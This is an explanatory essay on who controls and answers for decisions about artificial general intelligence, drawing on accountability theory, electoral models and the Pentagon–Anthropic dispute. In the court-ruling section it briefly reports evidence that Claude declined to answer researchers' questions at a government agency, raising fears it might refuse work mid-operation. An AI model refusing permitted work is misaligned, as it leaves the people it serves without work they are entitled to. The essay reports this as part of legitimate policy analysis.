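# Democratic accountability for decisions about artificial general intelligence

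## The decisions about AGI and who makes them now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a typical person. A handful of companies are trying to build it. Their executives and a few government officials currently decide whether that work goes ahead, how quickly, and with what precautions. Most people whose lives the results could change have no direct say in these decisions.

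In an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper remarked to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that nobody had voted on so large a change to society. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Cooper then asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

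The interview first aired in November 2025, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. A clip of it circulated again on social media a year later, and a columnist at Townhall, a conservative American site, thought it was new. In response to Cooper, the columnist argued that nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and nobody should have. On this view, voters choose who holds political power, while people who develop a technology answer to the market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government that is meant to regulate the effects. But CBS noted in its write-up of the interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. Ten months later, Congress had still imposed no rules on the technology, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for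 AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

### AGI, superintelligence and the companies at the frontier

Definitions of AGI vary. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal see something like a consensus on a system that matches or beats the median human at every cognitive function. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Lazar and Pascal (2023) report in *AGI and Democracy* that researchers also differ over which cognitive functions to include. A paper from Google DeepMind lists mathematical, spatial and social intelligence, among others, and the ability to learn new skills. Other researchers would add causal reasoning, or some ability to tell truth from falsehood. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether the same model is AGI, which makes it difficult to write laws about AGI.

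Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, but in the United States the word can now also refer to AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order takes its definition from the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, and so would include an email spam filter. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms in use on the websites of federal departments. A politician who promises American leadership in Super Intelligence may therefore mean something different by the word than one who wants to ban superintelligence.

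A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, puts the number of these companies at roughly five.

Their models can already do a great deal. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with an internal version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that computer checks certified the proof the next day. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

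### Five decisions

Amodei's phrase "these decisions" covers at least five decisions: whether to build AGI, how fast to build it, what safeguards to require, what to use it for, and who benefits. Different people make them, by different means, and someone can consistently want the public to control one and stay out of another.

Companies adopted AGI as a mission and investors paid for the work, without any legislature deciding that AGI should exist. Lazar and Pascal call this a choice made by "a few people at very few companies", and complain that public debate has gone straight to guardrails and skipped the question of whether people want AGI at all. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that takes up a version of that question, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the Act would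 prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Its permanent ban applies to superintelligence, a higher threshold than AGI.

The pace of AI development became a public dispute in the same month. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Trump refused, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, until recently the president's chief adviser on AI, told the companies that they could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* sets out both positions. Sacks was right that any one company can slow itself down, but Amodei argued that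 this would not be enough, so his essay asked for standards coordinated among democratic governments and for negotiations with China. Controlling the pace of the whole field requires binding all the companies at once, and agreements among competitors can run into antitrust law. One proposal before Congress would waive that law so that companies could coordinate on safety standards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* noted.

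The episode complicates Cooper's question because the unelected executives asked for limits and the elected president refused. If elections alone confer control over AI, his refusal was an exercise of that control. Yet Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

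The companies make most of the decisions about safeguards before a release. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, stress-tests each new version of Claude to see what damage it could do, including whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the federal government early access to new models, but does not require this, and expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), points to how much the order still sets up: secret benchmarks that the National Security Agency runs, and a period for government review before release. In September the White House added a voluntary accord with six companies.

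Binding rules come mainly from the states. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, is in force, with its own definitions and penalties, and New York and Illinois have passed comparable measures. These rules may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. A draft federal statute, the Great American AI Act, could also override several of the state laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

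OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power a government tester should have. In the blueprint that Khan examines, OpenAI proposes to require an evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Decisions about safeguards under Anthropic's plan would therefore also partly determine how quickly companies could deploy their models.

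The government has exerted the most power over how AI is used, mostly as a customer. Anthropic set "red lines" on what the government could do with its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which limits military contractors' dealings with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the move "retaliatory and punitive" in CBS News' *Full interview*. One can read this dispute as an elected administration insisting on its authority over a private firm, or as a firm defending limits that the public might well want. Either way, voters had not decided whether to allow the uses in question. Congress has addressed military uses more than most aspects of AI. Its defence act for 2026 includes provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems, as Tech Policy Press reported. Disputes over civilian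 uses can end up in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Amodei told CBS that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and might also help cure most cancers. Who ends up better off depends on ownership, prices, taxes and support for people who lose work. If nobody intervenes, the companies and their shareholders will settle much of this through ordinary business decisions. Congress has not funded ways for people to adjust. OpenAI's blueprint would not fill that gap because, as Khan observes, it limits "safety" to catastrophic risks and leaves out the displacement of workers.

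Money also bears on the other four decisions. Senator Brian Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public) would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Roll Call reported the speech in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Lazar and Pascal argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, their money determines its agenda whatever its corporate structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose board answered to a nonprofit mission. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after staff and investors revolted. The case shows that a board's formal power to dismiss an executive may be hard to use, though one case cannot prove a rule about all companies.

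The table sets out who holds the five decisions in the United States, and by what lever.

| Who | Decisions within reach | Lever | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and boards | All five | Company goals, research budgets, release dates, terms of use; a board can dismiss the chief executive | They make most of the decisions, under few binding rules |
| Investors | Whether, how fast, who gains | Supplying or withholding money; shareholders' votes | Large sums committed; Lazar and Pascal think these outweigh corporate structure |
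| President and executive branch | How fast, safeguards, uses | Executive orders, government contracts, security designations, the veto | Voluntary early access to models; no slowdown; Anthropic declared a supply chain risk |
| Congress | All five | Statutes, taxes, spending, hearings | Provisions on military use; no general rules for frontier developers |
| Regulators | Safeguards, some uses | Standards, testing, and enforcement where a statute allows it | Federal testers work with developers by agreement |
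| Courts | Safeguards, uses, who gains | Damages for harm; striking down or upholding laws | xAI's challenge to Colorado's law; developers face possible product-liability claims |
| US states | Safeguards, uses | State statutes with penalties | SB 53 in force in California; federal opposition to state rules |

A company can begin training a more powerful model without anyone else's agreement, but Congress needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature to regulate that training. The bills that would have set federal rules have stalled. While Congress delays, companies keep making these decisions.

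### How control is supposed to work

Representative democracy is government by officials whom citizens choose, and can remove, in regular elections. The public controls companies indirectly, through these officials. Voters elect legislators, who pass a statute that places duties on companies and gives an agency the authority and money to enforce them. The agency then works out the detailed rules. In the United States, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons for its decision, and a company that objects can go to court. The agency also checks what companies do and penalises those that break the rules. Companies must report to the agency, and the agency must answer to legislators, whom voters judge at the next election. Voters also have a more direct influence on agencies through an elected president, who appoints the heads of agencies and directs their work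 within the limits of the law. Voters don't need to know how to evaluate an AI model, as long as they can replace the people responsible for making sure that someone does.

California has most of this chain in place for frontier AI, since an elected legislature passed SB 53 and companies face penalties under it. The federal government has less of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models before release through partnerships with developers, but no statute obliges a company to take part. Reporting back to legislators is also weak. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal a developer would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact as a trade secret, while the yearly audit would test the company against that same framework. A legislator who relied on those reports would know roughly what the company chose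 to disclose. Khan proposes a detailed list of what each report must contain, with an unredacted copy for the regulator.

People who dislike this arrangement may have different complaints. Lazar and Pascal think it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI on their own authority, and would want public approval even if every model were safe. The Townhall columnist thinks that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent, and that a society that voted on each advance would probably stop advancing. Others care less about the principle than about whether Congress works. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, said in September that Congress was capable of passing stronger rules and blamed its leaders for the delay. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, listed things Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to manage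 AI.

These disagreements are about whether the public should control the decisions about AGI and whether it can. Answering one question does not answer the other.

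## What it means to hold a decision-maker accountable

Both disagreements depend on what it takes to hold someone accountable, and people use the word for almost anything they like about good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

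The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist, and it need not be the body that gave the actor its power. The duty to explain may come from statute or custom, and Bovens also includes duties taken on voluntarily, as when an organisation submits to an audit that no law requires. But the account has to go to somebody in particular who can question it, which rules out press releases and propaganda.

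Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, because otherwise an actor can supply information and ignore the reaction. Consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as damage to a reputation on television. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish an agency but can expose its mistakes, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

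By this test, California holds frontier developers accountable for their duties under SB 53, since a company that breaks the law faces penalties. A company that lets the federal testers at CAISI examine a model is only partly accountable, because it can refuse the next request without penalty.

Large organisations also create what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Hundreds of people at an AI company may contribute to the release of a model, and an outsider can rarely tell who was responsible for a mistake. A forum can hold the whole company liable, blame whoever is at the top, or try to work out what each person did. Anderson Cooper took the second approach when he questioned Anthropic's chief executive about AI. Blaming the person at the top is quick, but that person may not have known about the mistake.

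### Authorisation, responsiveness, transparency and participation

Authorisation is permission given before a decision, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense mostly comes afterwards. If a developer needed a government tester's approval before every release, as it might under Anthropic's proposal for federal law, that would be authorisation. The developer could get approval and never have to explain what happened next. Authorisation and accountability overlap when a regulator refuses permission for a new model because the company gave a poor account of the last one.

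Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes when citizens' preferences change. If President Trump had tightened the rules on AI because most people polled wanted stricter guardrails, he would have been responsive, even if he had explained himself to nobody. Conversely, a president can ignore the polls, defend that choice to voters and lose the next election. That president was accountable but unresponsive. (How closely policy follows opinion in practice is a separate question, which political scientists have tried to measure.)

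Transparency gives a forum information, but accountability also requires someone to use it. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued for access to its meetings and records, and one of them warned that contractors could influence recommendations on AI-enabled weapons. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records. The Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but the judge objected that this promise had to be trusted without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. If the groups win, the public will be able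 to read what the panel discussed, but its members still won't have to justify their advice to anyone who could penalise them for it.

Participation means taking part in a decision. When an agency invites comments on a proposed rule for testing AI models, anyone can write in, and the comments may improve the rule. But commenters don't judge the agency's past conduct and cannot penalize its officials if they dislike the result.

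### Elections as a contract with an agent

Voters hold officials accountable mainly through elections. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, treats an election as a principal-agent problem, in which voters (the principal) depend on the work of an official (the agent) but cannot fully observe it. Voters can see how well off they are at the end of a term, but cannot tell how much of that they owe to the official and how much to luck.

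In John Ferejohn's model, the voters' welfare is *a* × *θ*, where *a* is the official's effort and *θ* stands for circumstances outside the official's control. Voters set a threshold, *K*, and re-elect the official if their welfare reaches it. The official sees the circumstances before choosing how hard to work, and so knows that re-election requires an effort of *K*/*θ*. The official makes exactly that effort if keeping the job seems worth it, and otherwise makes none.

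Suppose voters set the threshold at 12. To meet it, the official needs an effort of 3 in good times, when *θ* is 4, and an effort of 12 in bad times, when *θ* is 1. In bad times, the official may give up and enjoy the office while it lasts. If the threshold is too high, officials give up too often, and if it is too low, they can meet it with little effort. Campaign promises make no difference, because nothing binds politicians to keep them. Challengers matter only because voters need somebody to replace the incumbent.

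In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on Ferejohn's paper, Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a flaw in his solution. Ferejohn had concluded that voters do best with a constant threshold, but they can get more effort from an official early on if the threshold becomes more lenient over time. The correction leaves the basic mechanism in place.

In Ferejohn's model, the more officials know that voters don't, the more they can exploit their position, and voters know little about what happens inside AI companies or classified programmes. Voters also lose much of their control when each group judges an official only by its own gains, because the official can then play groups off against one another. For example, a president could win re-election with the votes of people who profit from AI, while those who lost their jobs to it voted for someone else. Ferejohn concludes that voters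 keep control only if they judge incumbents by some measure of how the whole country is doing.

### Why an official might skip a precaution

Suppose an official can require a safety precaution before companies deploy a new kind of AI system. The precaution would delay products that people want, and the official would lose 2 percentage points of the vote for requiring it. Without it, there is a 10% chance that a serious harm appears before the next election and angry voters take away 15 points. The expected loss from skipping the precaution is 10% of 15, or 1.5 points. That is less than 2, so an official who cares only about votes skips it.

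The scale of the harm affects this calculation only through the 15-point penalty. If voters would punish a billion-dollar harm and a trillion-dollar harm equally, the official has the same reason to skip the precaution in both cases. The decision would change if voters threatened a penalty of more than 20 points, if they minded the precaution less, or if the chance of harm before the election rose above about 13%.

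Timing makes the incentive weaker still. If the overall risk stays at 10% but only a fifth of it falls before the election, the expected loss drops to 0.3 points. If all of the harm would come after the official has left office, the expected loss is zero. An official who cannot run again has no votes to lose whenever the harm comes, and may take the precaution out of conviction or skip it as a favour to friends. Trump is in this position, since the Constitution bars him from being elected a third time. Ferejohn suggests that political parties can help, because they outlast their leaders and have reasons to restrain them.

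The threat of removal from office works less well against harm that nobody can undo. In Ferejohn's model, elections repeat indefinitely, so voters can suffer one bad term, remove the incumbent and get better behaviour from the next. But if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), people can copy them, and no later government can take them back. The threat of removal therefore has to deter officials before the first mistake. The penalty is also limited, because an official can lose an office only once, however bad the disaster. This is a strong argument for requiring permission in advance when a mistake would be irreversible, though officials who can refuse permission may also block useful things.

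Real officials care about more than votes, and voters might reward a politician for taking precautions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether US voters do, by combining county-level data on disaster damage and federal disaster spending with results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated how each kind of spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each year.

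When disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the incumbent party's share of a county's vote rose by about 0.77 percentage points. The government spent roughly $27,000 on relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage, about half of that within a single election cycle. On average, the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

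Voters' short memories don't explain the results very well, because voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. People may prefer money in their own hands to public goods. Healy and Malhotra could not test another explanation, that news coverage makes relief more visible than preparedness.

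These findings suggest that the official in the example has even less incentive to prevent harm than the arithmetic implied. Disaster damage had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on the vote, so the penalty for allowing a harm may be well below 15 points, and an official might win some of it back by handing out relief. However, floods and hurricanes are familiar, and few people follow spending on flood control, whereas AI has become a prominent political issue. Voters who say they want stricter guardrails might reward a politician for them. But people can tell a pollster they want guardrails without voting on that basis, and the disaster study measured actual votes.

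### When officials who don't face elections decide better

If voters give officials poor incentives, it may be better to let some officials decide without answering to voters. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, work out when this is true. In their model, someone must choose between two policies and later make a second choice of the same kind. Officials know which policy is right, but voters don't. The popular policy is the one voters think is more likely to be right. Most officials want what fully informed voters would want, and the rest want the opposite.

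In Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's model, an official makes two decisions. A politician has to win re-election between them, while a "judge" stays in office regardless. "Judge" here means any official whose job doesn't depend on elections, which includes many regulators. Politicians want both to enact the policy they prefer and to stay in office. If they care more about staying in office, and voters won't find out before the election whether the first decision was right, they choose the popular policy even when they know it is wrong. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering.

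Suppose the popular policy is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share the voters' aims. The table gives the number of correct decisions, out of two, that voters can expect.

| Who decides | Officials care most about staying in office | Officials care most about their preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| An elected politician | 1.4 | 1.63 |
| An unelected "judge" | 1.6 | 1.6 |

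A politician who panders is right 60% of the time in the first decision, just like the voters. After the election, with no further vote to win, the politician follows his or her own preference and is right 80% of the time. A judge is right 80% of the time in both decisions. But when politicians follow their own preferences from the start, voters learn something about their aims from their decisions and can replace those who seem to want the wrong things. That is why elections do slightly better in the last column. If voters knew enough for the popular policy to be right 90% of the time, a referendum would do best in both columns.

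Maskin and Tirole's model gives reasons both for and against leaving decisions about AGI to politicians. Pandering disappears if voters are likely to learn before the election whether a decision was right, but the effects of a safety rule may take years to appear. Maskin and Tirole also find that politicians have less reason than judges to acquire expert knowledge, since they need only an opinion poll to find the popular choice. They conclude that judges should make highly technical decisions. But they would leave the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to politicians, who are likely to care more about their legacy when the stakes are high. The decision whether to build AGI is both highly technical and very important. A legislature could divide the problem by setting the goals itself and letting an agency choose the tests that models must pass.

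All of this assumes that officials know the right answer and that most of them share the public's aims. Researchers disagree about the risks of AGI, so perhaps no official knows the answer. A regulator who hopes to work for an AI company later may not want what the public wants. If only half of the officials shared the voters' aims, the judge would decide correctly half the time, and a referendum would do better.

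The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a supposedly better-qualified minority "guardianship." Handing some decisions to unelected officials falls well short of that, because elected legislators can still decide what to delegate. An official who never faces voters may also be accountable in other ways. For example, the head of an agency who has to defend decisions in court and before Congress meets Bovens's definition of accountability.

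### An executive testifies to Congress

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer testifies before a Senate committee about the safety of the company's models. The hearing has most of Bovens's elements of accountability. The executive explains the company's conduct to a specific forum, whose members ask questions and can say publicly what they think of the answers. If the committee issues a subpoena, the executive has a legal duty to attend. An executive who comes by invitation has only an informal duty, which Bovens also accepts.

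The consequences are less certain. A bad performance on television can harm the executive's reputation and the company's share price, and lying to Congress is a crime. But a committee cannot fine a company for having a safety policy the committee dislikes. That would require a statute, which Congress has yet to pass. Bovens would probably still call the hearing a case of accountability, since he requires only that consequences be possible. It is a weak case, however, as long as everyone expects Congress to do nothing, and it would be stronger if the committee had a bill close to passing.

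The committee also needs information that the company didn't select. Defense Daily reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests. The directive would cover a developer that sells AI to the armed forces. The president's staff would then have a part in what Congress learns about the government's use of AI, which Congress is supposed to oversee.

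### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over military use of Claude is a harder case because both sides could claim to be defending democracy. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026) and threatened to cancel the contract. Amodei refused in late February, and Hegseth labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March.

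The Pentagon's argument starts from elections. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress decides what is lawful. A company's terms of use go through none of these steps. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as Common Dreams reported. He also denied that the military wanted to conduct mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, or to build weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the quarrel was mainly about who had the right to set them.

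Amodei accepted much of this. According to DW, he said that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases. He argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A practice can therefore be lawful even though no legislature has considered it on this scale. Amodei also argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to operate weapons without people.

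On this view, Anthropic was protecting the public until Congress acted. But nobody chose Anthropic for that role, and another company might set different limits or none. Still, Anthropic did not stop the government from using its own tools or another supplier's. By September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A refusal to supply looks more like a veto on public policy when there are few frontier developers and the others might impose the same limits.

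When the Pentagon punished Anthropic, it was exercising control, which is broader than accountability and includes orders, contracts and financial pressure. The department was a dissatisfied customer that could exclude a supplier, and it had a direct interest in the outcome. Anthropic's lawsuits then made the Pentagon the actor under Bovens's definition, because it had to justify its decision to judges, who could overturn it.

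So far the judges have disagreed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Hegseth relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that his action under one of them was unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

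The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to work during a military operation. It had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that this law requires no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

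The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. A forum that defers so much to the actor is a weak check on it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

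Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On the same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms also forbid weapons development and battle management. Those limits are much wider than the two Amodei defended in February, so the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the company prohibits.

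Neither court has to decide whether Americans want the military to use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Voters could punish the president's party for such uses, but they may never learn about them if the work is classified. Some members of Congress have access to classified information, and Congress could write limits that bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in February that he was "deeply disturbed" by reports that the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His objection brought the matter to the public's attention, but turning it into a rule would take a majority in each chamber.

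## Whether building AGI needs the public's consent

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the government could use a system that already existed. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal think democracies should first decide whether they want AGI to exist at all. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, make an argument with roughly four premises and a conclusion:

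1. AGI would reshape everyone's life, perhaps more than any earlier invention.
2. Its arrival is a choice. People can slow or stop a technology, as they did with human cloning.
3. In a democracy, choices of this kind belong to the people, who govern as equals, at least through their representatives.
4. A few people at a few companies are making this choice on their own authority.
5. So it is undemocratic to pursue AGI without the public's approval.

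Lazar and Pascal could accept AGI if the public chose it. They would then want close democratic oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

Lazar and Pascal want authorisation beforehand, and not only accountability afterwards, because they expect people to willingly let AGI govern them, even if it is safe and does what they ask. A system that outperformed most people at every cognitive task would probably also be better at governing. Schools, workplaces and government agencies would be tempted to let it carry out their rules, then write them, and eventually decide what they are for. Voters might then still have elections but little left to decide, including whether AGI had been a mistake.

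In November 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely made a blunter version of the argument in his newsletter, Obsolete. Responding to an Axios report, Amodei had just said that he wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely replied that any such process would start with whether to build the technology. Instead, companies ask people how they would adjust it, as when Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude. Lovely considers this little better than market research, because the company chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers. Lazar and Pascal likewise distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control.

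Lovely also predicts that the public would say no. He asked Amodei whether any country's voters would choose to build a technology designed to replace their labour. Polls give Lovely some support, but the answer might depend on which effects of AI the question mentions. Voters who would reject a machine that takes their jobs might approve one that cures most cancers, and Amodei has said that AI could do both. The argument for consent doesn't depend on Lovely's prediction, and anyone who thinks the public has a right to decide has to accept that it might approve AGI.

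Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* goes further and calls the companies' conduct tyranny. It quotes Altman telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, which OpenAI never did. Altman also said that as an outsider he would have asked why these people got to decide what happened to him, which suggests that the demand for consent doesn't come only from people hostile to AI.

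### Effects that nobody can refuse

One objection is that AGI may not reshape everyone's life, though the companies building AGI can't easily say this because they predict that it will. Another is that even if it does, this doesn't give the public a right to decide whether it gets built. The shipping container put dockworkers out of work in ports around the world, and few people think its inventors should have put it to a public vote.

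Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, Himmelreich holds that a practice might need democratic approval if it coerces people, if its effects pervade their lives, or if it ties them into a system of cooperation. He thinks AI does none of these things by itself. When a court uses an algorithm to help decide a sentence, for example, the coercion comes from the court, which sent people to prison before it had the algorithm.

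Jonne Maas and Aarón Moreno Inglés reply that this argument covers only one application at a time. Hospitals, banks and courts have adopted AI, so nobody can live a normal life in a modern society without being subject to it. They call this coercion in a broader sense. That stretches the word, since electricity would be coercive too. Still, it matters whether people can opt out. Avoiding chatbots wouldn't protect someone from a pandemic that a terrorist designed with a model's help.

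The blogger Andy Masley is generally impatient with complaints that AI is undemocratic, but he agrees about dangers of this kind. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he says that citizens should control whether their neighbours have access to nuclear weapons, and that AI could impose comparable risks, including existential ones. He also thinks people may demand protection if AI concentrates wealth and power in the companies that build it. So the size of an effect may matter less than whether people can refuse it and how bad it could be. Lazar and Pascal's first premise would be stronger if it said that AGI would expose everyone to serious dangers they cannot avoid.

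Himmelreich wrote about AI in general, when AGI seemed more distant, and he argued against mass participation. He thinks it would take so many resources that it would create injustices of its own, and that the public would overlook moral problems. He would rather democratise the agencies and executives that already make collective decisions. Lazar and Pascal could agree with much of this, because they accept that people may govern through representatives. An act of Congress that authorised work on AGI under certain conditions, and told an agency to enforce them, might satisfy all three. Himmelreich's objections count more against proposals to consult the public at every stage of a model's design.

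### Innovation without permission

The Townhall columnist who thought nobody should have elected Amodei argues that fear tends to outweigh everything else when people vote on something new. The columnist cites a line often attributed to Henry Ford, that his customers would have asked for faster horses, as evidence that ordinary people can't see the future. But failing to imagine a car is different from voting to ban one, and the columnist doesn't name a useful invention that voters blocked.

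Lazar and Pascal want a vote on AGI because of how much it could change, but they don't propose one on every invention. However, opponents of other technologies could make the same argument. "Transformative" is a vague standard for deciding which inventors need permission, so the premise that such choices belong to the people needs a limit.

Masley illustrates why the limit matters with an imagined town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If residents vote on everything that gets built, the mosque will probably lose. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy, in which a majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone else. He prefers pluralist democracy, which gives people control over how they are governed but stops them from overriding one another's choices. By the same reasoning, if a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and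 the rest don't care, the product should still be allowed to exist.

This is a good argument against banning chatbots just because most people find them distasteful. It is a weaker argument for letting a company build AGI, because a Catholic who dislikes the mosque can stay away from it, but nobody could stay away from a system that reshaped the economy or got out of control. Free societies already require permission to sell some products. A drug company, for example, can't sell a new medicine just because some patients want it. Regulators normally approve medicines under laws passed by legislators, without asking voters about each one.

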